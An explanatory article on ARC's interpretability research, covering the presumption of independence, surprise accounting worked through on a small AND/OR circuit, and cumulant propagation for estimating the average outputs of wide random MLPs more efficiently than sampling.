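# Treating the unexplained parts of a neural network as noise

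## What does it mean to treat part of a network as noise?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that uses numbers (weights) set by training, not by a designer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how those weights produce the network's behaviour, but they rarely explain all of it. A typical explanation covers only some of the weights, or some of the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output (its activations). This gap does little harm when the explanation is a description in words. But to calculate a number from the explanation, such as how often the network will be right or how likely a rare failure is, researchers have to assume something about the part they haven't explained. They usually assume that it behaves like random noise, unrelated to the part they already understand.

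In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses a small circuit in an image-recognition network. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer to another in a later layer. A researcher can infer from these 25 weights that activity in the early detector drives the late one. But the late detector has other inputs, and one of them could be an "anti-early curve detector", a neuron that cancels the early detector's signal before it has any effect. The researcher's description of the weights would still be accurate, but the conclusion about the late detector would be false. A formal guarantee would need a proof that no such neuron exists. In practice, researchers assume there is none because nobody has pointed one out.

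The residue of an explanation is everything it leaves out. In the curve example, the residue includes all the other neurons that feed the late detector. The noise model is the probability distribution that the explainer puts in place of the residue. Here the explainer might assume that the other inputs add up to a value centred on zero and unrelated to the early detector's activity. The assumption that they are unrelated matters most. Large but unrelated inputs would only blur the late detector's response, whereas an anti-detector is dangerous because its activity varies with the early detector's.

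### Whose randomness it is

A trained network of this kind is deterministic, so it computes the same activations every time it is given the same image. The word "noise" therefore describes the explainer's model of the network rather than the network itself.

The digits of π are a familiar example of something fixed that people treat as random. Anyone with a computer can print millions of them. But if you asked most people what share are 0s, they would treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and answer one in ten. Nobody has proved this. People assume it because they have noticed no pattern that would make 0 more or less common than the other digits.

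ARC has a similar example in which the best guess changes even though the digits being guessed are fixed. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Without computing any roots, the best guess is 4.5 for each of the twenty digits, or 90 in total. Someone who computes the first root finds that its digit is 5 and raises the guess to 90.5. The second root's digit is 4, which brings the guess back to 90.

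ARC calls this sort of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It starts by assuming that there is no structure, then makes a best guess based on whatever structure someone has pointed out. Structure here means any regularity that changes the best estimate once it is known. The word "explanation" is slightly misleading, because a person doesn't have to be able to understand one. *Competing with sampling* says it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, with an algorithm turning it into an estimate. ARC now also uses the term "mechanistic estimates", which its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes as estimates made without ever running the model.

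### The presumption of independence

The rule behind all this got its name from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If you have estimates for two quantities X and Y and know nothing about how they are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The three authors credit the rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in a 2012 blog post on a problem in number theory. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, also names Tao's post as perhaps the closest earlier work. The three authors added the problem of making the rule precise. They listed properties that a good "heuristic estimator" (a program that turns arguments into estimates) should have, but knew of no estimator that has them all.

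Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the expected number of pairs up to N is about N/(ln N)². But when x is a prime above 2, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The method is meant to take in such corrections, and the known ones together raise the estimate by about 30%.

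The same argument applied to x and x + 1 gives the same count and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two sorts of uncertainty. The estimated probabilities cover the possibility that the count might come out high or low by chance, but not that the estimate might be overturned when someone notices a relation it missed, which they call defeasibility. A heuristic probability of 99.9% therefore doesn't mean being right 999 times in 1,000.

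The overlooked structure is obvious with x and x + 1, but it can take real mathematics to find. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the naive estimate is that solutions almost surely exist but are sparse, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search that far finds none, which is only mildly surprising because the noise model gives it a probability of about 5%. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution arises this way from smaller ones. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so accounting for this structure lowers the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

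The same failure occurs in a circuit, which is closer to a neural network. Christiano and colleagues draw one with three input bits in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Treating every gate's inputs as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of being on and the output a 30/64 chance, or about 47%. The true figure for the output is 25%, because the two AND gates share an input. Mark Xu, one of the authors, described the equivalent method for neural networks in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast. It carries the average of every value forward through the network, multiplying averages wherever the network multiplies values. He expected this to do well on randomly initialised networks, where there is no reason to expect correlations to go in one direction rather than the other. Even there the method needs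 corrections, because it predicts that a value averaging zero has an average square of zero, when the average square of anything that varies is positive.

Correctly pointing out a piece of structure can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that A = 1, so the guess rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who can choose which facts to present can make the estimate worse on purpose.

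### Random compared with what?

Calling something random means imagining that it was drawn from a population. That population, with its probabilities, is the reference class. Harald Cramér proposed a famous one in number theory. The primes aren't actually random, but his model treats them as a random set that includes each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x, and predicts that they have any property such a set would almost surely have. Christiano and colleagues find the model useful but unsatisfying, partly because mathematicians decide by informal judgement which questions it suits. They also point out that repairing it is risky. If an explainer may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, the model can be made to support any conclusion.

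We could treat the unexplained part of the curve circuit as a random draw from any of several distributions. One covers all networks of the same shape with random weights, and another covers all the networks that the same training procedure might have produced. A neuron that cancels the curve detector would be an unlikely accident in a network with random weights. Whether it would also be unlikely in a trained network depends on what training rewards.

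### Weights, activations and errors

Explainers apply the word "noise" to at least three kinds of thing, and the assumption means something different for each.

Before training, a network's weights are random, so a noise model of them is true. ARC describes networks at that stage as part of the "base case" of its programme, by analogy with a proof by induction. After training, the weights are fixed numbers shaped by that training, and treating the unexplained ones as random is a bet that training left nothing in them that matters for the question at hand.

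Unlike weights, unexplained activations vary with the input. An explainer may know every weight exactly and still be unable to follow how a million activations vary together. The noise model supplies assumptions about the shape of this variation and, most importantly, assumes that the activations vary independently. This can greatly simplify the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider 15 frictionless billiard balls that start out moving on the left half of a table, and ask how likely it is that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. Describing the exact state takes 60 numbers, and their distribution soon becomes too messy to track. Treating the balls as independent of one another reduces the problem to tracking a distribution over the four numbers that describe one ball.

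The error from treating part of a network as noise can fall entirely in rare cases. Xu gives the example of a diamond watched by a camera and a scale. Both usually report a diamond because the diamond is there, and each occasionally misfires on its own. An explanation can account for 99.9% of the variation and still leave out the case in which both misfire at once, since that almost never happens. If someone then tampers with both instruments, the omitted case is what explains their readings, even though leaving it out made almost no difference on average.

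Finally, the noise can be the error of an approximation rather than a part of the network. The explainer replaces a complicated sum with a simpler one and treats the difference as if it had no particular direction. ARC did this with a small transformer whose accuracy other researchers had bounded by proof. It approximated the error terms that the proofs had bounded, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds did. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue that a heuristic estimator ought not to be able to predict its own errors. If an explainer could predict that the leftover error will probably be positive, the estimate should already include it. The principle is easy to accept, but the paper's attempts to state it formally ran into trouble, and ARC leaves the correct statement open.

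### Drawn once, or redrawn for each input

A noise model can fix one random residue and keep it for all inputs, or it can pick a fresh one every time. On any single input the two may agree exactly. A coin that ARC uses to illustrate subjective probability shows where they part. Somebody picks a number p at random between 0 and 1 and mints a coin that lands heads with probability p. Let each flip stand for one input:

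- Redrawn for each input (a new coin for every flip): ten heads in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024.
- Drawn once (the same coin for all ten flips): ten heads in a row have a chance of 1 in 11.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased toward heads or toward tails. The chance of heads on the first flip is one half whether we keep flipping that coin or pick a new one for each flip, but the biases average out over many flips only if we pick new coins. A network's weights are like the single coin, since the same weights process every input. If an explainer models their effect as fresh noise on each input, the errors will seem to cancel over a large test set when they may all be in the same direction.

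The billiard table has this flaw. Under the independence assumption, every pair of balls has a new chance to collide at each moment. But if all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, at well-separated positions, they never collide and never leave the left half. Such starts are very unlikely, but because a ball's direction persists, they account for most of the bias towards the left that remains after a long time. The true bias shrinks roughly as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time elapsed. In the noise model it shrinks exponentially, which is eventually far too fast.

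### Why anyone assumes it

Mathematicians would prefer a proof, but a proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound, and the guarantee gets looser as these terms accumulate. A layer of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs. It is also notoriously hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π. When a proof fails, the checker can return no answer, but an estimator has to return a number, so it needs a default for the pairs nobody has examined. Zero is the obvious default when there is no reason to guess a positive or negative relation.

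An easier way to get a number is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. Sampling needs no noise model for the residue, because every run includes the residue. Christiano and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that when a circuit outputs 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, this is more convincing than a heuristic estimate that it nearly always does, since no overlooked consideration can undermine it. But sampling cannot measure very rare events. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Sampling also doesn't explain the result, since a cryptographically scrambled copy of the circuit would give the same average. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the group has organised its work since 2025 around outperforming random sampling, which makes sampling the baseline for any explanation that treats the unexplained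 parts as noise.

Three questions remain. When is it honest to call the unexplained part noise, since "nobody has pointed anything out" may only mean that nobody looked? If the assumption is false, how large are the errors, whether in an estimate of accuracy or in ARC's count of how surprising a behaviour still is after it has been explained? And does it make sense to ask for an explanation of the noise itself, when the network is one fixed object and the explainer chooses the population around it?

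## How is the part left random counted in bits?

If a network's behaviour would be very unlikely under the noise model, the explainer has probably missed something. ARC built a measure on this idea, which it calls surprise accounting. It asks how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

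The surprise of an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. One head from a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row carry 10. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits, so the two terms can be added together.

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation needs and that nobody had a reason to expect. If an explanation relies on some weight being positive, and the weight could as easily have been negative, that adds 1 bit. Facts that follow from earlier ones add nothing, and neither do steps that would be valid for any weights, such as the rescaling of neurons in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which turns a network into an exactly equivalent one. A long derivation can therefore add only a few bits, as long as few things in it had to turn out a particular way.

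The noise model affects the second term because it sets the probability of the observed behaviour. If that behaviour is certain, the term is zero.

Without the first term, anyone could get a perfect score by listing everything the network does. ARC compares its two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, which involve a similar trade-off. The proofs that other researchers wrote about the small transformer's accuracy range from a very long check of every input, which gives the exact answer, to a very short proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which is useless. Length and tightness have different units, so you can't use them to decide whether a slightly longer proof with a slightly better bound is an improvement. ARC's two terms are both in bits, so you can add them.

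### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Jacob Hilton of ARC works through the method on a circuit small enough to check completely. It has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Four gates each take a pair of inputs, two more gates combine the outputs of those four, and one gate combines the outputs of those two. A second half with the same layout takes the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. Every gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE when at least one is. Some wires carry a NOT, which flips the signal. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, even though its arrangement looks haphazard.

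To put a price on explanations of this, Hilton imagines that a coin flip decided whether each of the 15 gates is an AND or an OR, and that another decided whether each of the 30 wires entering a gate has a NOT. (That reference class is a somewhat arbitrary choice.) Four explanations, each adding to the one before, then have these totals:

| Structure noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
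|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, everything in the circuit is random, including the final gate, so the output on any input is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE. The probability of getting TRUE 256 times is then 2⁻²⁵⁶. This calculation assumes that the 256 outputs are independent, although one fixed circuit produces them all. The same assumption causes a large error in both 107-bit figures.

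The second explanation specifies only that the final gate is an OR. The other 14 gates and all the NOTs are still treated as random, so the two signals reaching the final gate behave like independent coin flips, and at least one of them is TRUE three-quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. Specifying the final gate takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise by almost 150 bits. This is still far from a proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE, since many circuits that end in an OR sometimes output FALSE.

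Next, Hilton compares the NOTs on each wire in the top half with those on its counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT, so the two wires always carry opposite values. In the other seven pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs had a 1 in 2 chance of fitting this pattern, so noticing it adds 15 bits to the count, which makes 16 with the bit for the OR.

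The choice between AND and OR at the other 14 gates is still random at this stage, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. For two wires that are each TRUE half the time, their correlation is the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. It starts at −1, because the first pairs always disagree. Now take a gate in the first layer of the top half, with inputs a and b, and its counterpart in the bottom half, which receives the opposites of a and b. There are two cases:

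- If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite. This is De Morgan's law: "a AND b" is TRUE exactly when "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)" is FALSE. The correlation stays at −1.
- If both gates are ANDs, they disagree when a and b are equal and both output FALSE when a and b differ. They agree half the time, so the result is 0. Two ORs give the same result.

Someone who hasn't looked at the gates treats them as independent coin flips, so the two cases are equally likely and the average is −0.5. The NOTs on the next wires don't change this, because they come in matching pairs.

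Hilton gives only a rough justification for the halving at later layers and leaves the precise argument, which is short, to the reader. Suppose the wires entering two corresponding gates have correlation r. If we score the outputs by agreements minus disagreements as before, the score is (1 + r)²/4 when the gates are of the same type and −(1 − r)²/4 when they are of different types. The average is r/2. At the second layer r is −0.5, so the two cases give 1/16 and −9/16, with an average of −0.25. At the third layer they give 9/64 and −25/64, with an average of −0.125, which is the correlation between the two wires that enter the final OR.

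The output is FALSE only when both of those wires are FALSE. The chance of that would be 1/4 if the wires were unrelated, but the correlation lowers it to (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 22%. TRUE now has a probability of 0.78125, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits. The explainer has used 15 bits to save slightly more than 15.

The correlation fades from −1 to −0.125 only because the calculation averages over gates that nobody has examined. Hilton examines them and finds that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This covers seven more pairs and adds seven bits. The two gates in a pair never match, so the correlation stays at −1 throughout. The bottom half therefore computes the exact opposite of the top half, and the OR of anything and its opposite is TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

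At this point the explanation is also a proof, because the conclusion no longer depends on the noise model. The best explanation won't always be a proof. For example, if the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

Even in the finished explanation, nearly half of the circuit is still random. The explanation leaves open which gates in the top half are ANDs and which of its wires have NOTs, and the argument works either way. The circuit involves 45 binary choices, one for each of its 15 gates and 30 wires. Of these, 22 are free: seven for the gates in the top half, 14 for its wires, and one for whether the last two wires both have a NOT or both lack one. The explanation fixes the other 23, which are the 23 bits.

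### Two patterns that are worth little alone

Describing the NOT pattern and the AND and OR pattern together takes 22 bits and removes 106 bits from the part left random. The NOT pattern alone lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Describing the AND and OR pattern first would raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits. The description would add seven bits without reducing the random part, because with the NOTs still random, the two signals reaching the final gate would be unrelated whatever the gates were.

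A search that tries one of these patterns at a time and keeps only those that clearly save more bits than they take to describe would stop at about 107 bits and treat the rest of the circuit as noise. This matters because ARC wanted to automate the search. Its 2024 outline starts from a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of wires in the circuit. Gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments also used to train networks, would then tune these parameters to lower total surprise while the network was training. Tuning all the parameters together is better than testing them one by one, but the circuit suggests that the first steps towards the right explanation may barely lower total surprise.

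### When to stop looking

The circuit alone doesn't rule out a further pattern that would bring the total below 23, but Hilton has reason to think there isn't one because he built the circuit. He chose the seven gates and 14 possible NOTs of the top half at random, made a negated copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the halves with an OR. This design forces the copy's 21 choices to mirror the originals, makes the last two wires match, and fixes the final gate, which accounts for all 23 bits. He acknowledges that he may have overlooked some redundancy in the construction, or that the random half may have a pattern by chance.

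The general version of this compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. Picking the best of 2ᵏ random candidates takes k bits of optimization. Someone drawing random circuits would need about 2²³ of them, or roughly eight million, to find one that fits Hilton's pattern by luck, so finding it takes about 23 bits of optimization. If the total surprise equals the bits of optimization, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC calls this a "full understanding".

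The comparison also shows when an explainer has stopped too early. At 107 bits, the coincidence in the circuit's behaviour exceeds the design that went into it by about 84 bits. Hilton defends the principle that such a coincidence has a reason, although the reason may be a heuristic argument and not a proof. He requires a property so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance, which is much stricter than requiring it to be unlikely for one random circuit. On the 107-bit account, our circuit meets this requirement, because the reference class contains only 2⁴⁵ circuits and even searching through all of them would apply only 45 bits of selection. An explainer could therefore have concluded that the account was missing something without knowing how Hilton built the circuit.

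Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization training applied to a trained network, but the number can't exceed the bits that the weights take up. An explanation whose surprise exceeds this limit is therefore a bad one. Staying under the limit doesn't make an explanation good, because training may have used far fewer bits than the weights can hold. ARC uses the limit to reject explanations of deep networks that work through every case separately, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the surprise soon far exceeds the size of the weights. For a network with ten parameters, the same kind of analysis came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimization involved.

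Knowing when to stop doesn't help find the explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers whether explanations might have no more parameters than the models they explain, so that a search could find both together. It drops this version because of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a correlation between cells might take a particular pattern of 250 cells. Some patterns are still easy to find. Gliders, which travel across the grid, often form from random starting positions, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation will find them. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC found this plausible, but had no strong argument for it and no clear counterexample.

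### What may stay random

A residue can be left random if describing more of it would not lower the total number of bits. In the finished account of the circuit, the top half may stay random because the output is already certain, so specifying its gates and NOTs would take 21 bits and save none. At the 107.17-bit stage, the gates could not be left random, because using seven bits to describe them would save 91.

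Whether a part may stay random depends on which behaviour needs explaining. If the question were how often the top half on its own outputs TRUE, its gates would matter a great deal, and the explainer would have to describe them. So gates that count as "noise" in this sense for one question can be structure for another.

Memorised facts are a harder case, because the best possible explanation may be a full description of every detail. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. With no explanation, its perfect score carries 1,000 bits of surprise. A lookup table of all the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is unchanged. Such a table would be worthless for Hilton's circuit, where listing the 256 outputs takes 256 bits and the real explanation takes only 23. But if the 1,000 answers have no pattern, training had to apply about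 1,000 bits of selection to get them all right, so the total already matches the optimization and there is no better explanation to look for.

If the answers do follow a rule, and the network computes it with machinery that takes 50 bits to specify, the total falls to 50 and the table is no longer acceptable. ARC's position is that a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless an account of how the network generalises has lower total surprise. I think this is right, though it may not satisfy someone who wants insight. If the 1,000 facts are arbitrary, there is no deeper reason for them to find.

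### How this differs from minimum description length

This closely resembles minimum description length, a statistical method for choosing between models of a dataset. It adds the bits needed to describe each model to the bits needed to describe the data given that model, and picks the model with the smallest total. ARC points to a close relative, the Bayesian information criterion, which likewise adds a penalty for a model's parameters to a measure of how badly the model fits.

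Minimum description length selects a model, whereas surprise accounting scores explanations of a model that someone has already chosen. If we apply minimum description length to the circuit, the natural dataset is the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The method would replace Hilton's circuit with one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or, if it has to use gates, with "x₁ OR (NOT x₁)". It would be hard to find a better summary of the data, but this doesn't explain why the 15 gates that Hilton wired together never output FALSE. Someone explaining a given network has to account for its puzzling parts and can't remove them by choosing a simpler model.

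The two ideas are still closely related. Writing out the circuit gate by gate takes 45 bits. Someone who knows the pattern can do it in 22, and the 23 bits saved equal the surprise of the explanation. ARC's current best guess is that some form of compression is the right way to communicate structure in general. It draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, but admits that it has no good way yet to encode structure or to use all the structure it is shown.

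### From circuits to networks

The circuit example starts from a known fact, because anyone can check all 256 inputs. With a real network, the interesting claims are usually ones nobody can check, such as that the network never does some dangerous thing. An explainer can start from a weaker claim that sampling supports, such as that the dangerous behaviour occurs less than once in a million inputs. She looks for the explanation of this claim with the lowest total surprise, then uses it to estimate how likely the behaviour is.

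For example, suppose we knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, which allows at most two exceptions. Without an explanation, that fact would still carry about 241 bits of surprise, so the 23-bit explanation would probably remain the best available, and it implies that there are no exceptions. The approach depends on the explanation of the common behaviour also covering the rare cases. It does so here because the circuit's two halves are exact opposites on every input.

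By January 2026, when it published *AlgZoo*, ARC was putting less weight on surprise accounting. It still uses total surprise to define full understanding, but in practice it mostly compares an estimate's squared error with the computation spent on it. ARC generally considers it easier to match sampling on that measure than to reach full understanding.

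## How well does the assumption work when the weights really are random?

The presumption of independence is most likely to hold in an untrained network, because the weights really are random draws. It can still fail when two parts share an input, as they did in the circuit of AND and XOR gates. A similar circuit shows how to correct the error.

Mean propagation, the method of carrying averages forward that Xu described, can give wrong estimates when gates share an input. One example is (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is independently TRUE half the time. The method gives each inner gate a 1/4 chance of being TRUE and the output a chance of 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The true chance is 1/8, because the output is TRUE exactly when all three inputs are. The estimate is half the true value because the method treats the inner gates as independent, although both use x₂.

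Covariance propagation tracks the covariances between pairs of quantities as well as their averages. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. With TRUE as 1 and FALSE as 0, the inner gates compute x₁x₂ and x₂x₃. Their covariance is the average of x₁ times the average of x₃ times the variance of x₂, or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. The method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 computes the average of a product as the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here that gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, the exact answer.

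### From pairs to cumulants

Tracking the covariance between each pair of variables isn't always enough. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips scored +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero, and an estimate based only on averages and covariances gives 0 for the average of XYZ. But XYZ is always 1, because XY equals Z and Z times itself is 1.

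A cumulant measures the part of a joint dependence that smaller groups don't account for. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean. The second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance, and κ(X, X) is the variance. For three quantities,

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

In the coin example, every term is zero except the last, which is 1. The general formula has one term for each way of dividing the quantities into groups. If the quantities have a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), all their cumulants of third order and above are zero, so those cumulants describe how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

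Cumulant propagation carries the cumulants up to some order K through the network and sets nearly all the others to zero. Mean propagation is the case K = 1 and covariance propagation is K = 2. The computation required grows quickly with K. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. The residue is any dependence among the activations that the tracked cumulants don't capture, and the noise model assumes there is none.

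### One network at a time

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC tested the assumption in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), using multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each layer multiplies its n inputs by an n-by-n grid of weights and then applies an activation function to each result. They mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each weight is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate the average of each output.

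This average is over inputs, for one particular network whose weights the algorithm can read. Most of the theory of random networks instead fixes the inputs and averages over the weights. Physicists call the first average "quenched" and the second "annealed", and the two can differ a lot. Here, the average over weights is exactly zero for every output, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive. In a particular network, though, the ReLU outputs have positive averages, which the last layer combines into average outputs that are usually not zero. Wu and colleagues estimate these average outputs, and average over weights only afterwards, when they score the errors.

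The method uses every weight and doesn't treat the weights as noise. Their randomness matters only because it gives a reason to expect the neglected cumulants to be small.

For K = 2 the calculation goes like this:

1. Start from the inputs, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The list of means μ becomes Wμ, and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step introduces no new error.
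3. Apply the activation function, pretending that the values entering it are jointly Gaussian. A one-dimensional integral gives the mean and variance of each neuron's output. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance by the average slope of the activation function at both neurons.
4. Repeat for every layer, then multiply by the last weight matrix and report the means.

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If two neurons have Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, their average slopes are both 1/2, so a covariance of c before the ReLU becomes about c/4 after it. c/4 is the first term of an infinite series in powers of c, and the next is about 0.08c². The series comes from expanding ReLU in Hermite polynomials, roughly as a Taylor series expands a function in powers of x.

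With larger K, the weight step stays simple because it only multiplies a cumulant of order k by k factors of W. The activation step gets harder because a curved or bent activation function creates new dependencies. If one neuron is correlated with two others, the outputs of all three can have a nonzero third-order cumulant even when their inputs had none. Wu and colleagues derive a formula with a term for each way this can happen, and drop the terms that should be small.

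Random weights make most dependencies between neurons small. Each input to an activation function is a sum of n randomly weighted contributions, so by the central limit theorem it should be close to Gaussian. The covariance of two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, and dependencies that can only be described using three or more neurons are generally smaller still.

### Beating the sampling baseline

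Sampling is a simple baseline. With N random inputs, its mean squared error divided by the variance of a single output is exactly 1/N. Each input takes about n² arithmetic steps per layer in a network of width n, so at a fixed depth, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reduce this error to ε².

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks of fixed depth whose width n grows. The first shows that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in at most about n²/ε² steps, which matches sampling up to a constant factor, provided the target ε doesn't shrink faster than every power of n. The second shows that, for targets of about 1/n² or smaller, a version that compresses the larger tables of cumulants needs only about n/ε² steps, making it faster than sampling by a factor of n. Both proofs assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the researchers believe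 the results extend to it.

Both theorems rest on the fact that tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. The basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) steps to do this, whereas sampling would need n^K inputs and so about n^(K+2) steps. The basic algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of about n when the target error is 1/n^K for a whole number K. If the target is only slightly below 1/n², the algorithm has to use K = 3, which gives more accuracy than needed and can eliminate its advantage over sampling. The compressed version is still faster than sampling in that case.

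The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. To get the true averages, the researchers ran about 17 billion inputs through each network. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With 8, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

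These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC acknowledges that its code often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time, because nobody has seriously optimised it. The count also leaves out repeated work that better code could avoid.

Depth is the larger problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly follow this curve in deep networks. Under that formula, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16 when K = 4, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow this way. The theorems imply that a wide enough network would restore the advantage over sampling at any fixed depth, but nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

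In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. A comment under a LessWrong post by ARC's Eric Neyman suggests that this may happen because many of the series involved never converge. The first few terms of such a series bring the estimate closer to the truth, but later ones can take it further away.

ARC thinks its methods can be improved a lot, and in May 2026 it opened a public contest to find out how. The first networks had width 256 and 8 hidden layers, the depth at which its own method had started to lose. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, each entry had a budget of about 34 billion operations per network, enough to sample roughly 32,000 inputs. Contestants may use sampling. Later rounds used deeper networks, and two contestants' write-ups describe very different approaches to them.

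*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) presents an estimator for networks with 32 hidden layers. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so the estimator handles the input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. It computes this average with a cubature rule, a weighted sum of values at chosen points.

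The other, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), mixes 75% covariance propagation with 25% sampling, for networks of width 1,024 with 16 hidden layers. Mixing helps because the two methods' errors have different causes. If the errors are unrelated and sampling's mean squared error is three times covariance propagation's, 75/25 is the best mixture, and its mean squared error is 25% lower than covariance propagation's. The contestant reports a 24.85% improvement over a baseline on 100 public networks, about what we'd expect if the baseline was covariance propagation alone. AIcrowd ranks the final entries on fresh networks, so we can't tell from either write-up which approach is best.

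### Rare events

Cumulant propagation does especially well on events too rare to sample. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Their networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, counting the threshold as one. They used K = 3, which took about as much arithmetic as sampling 5,695 inputs.

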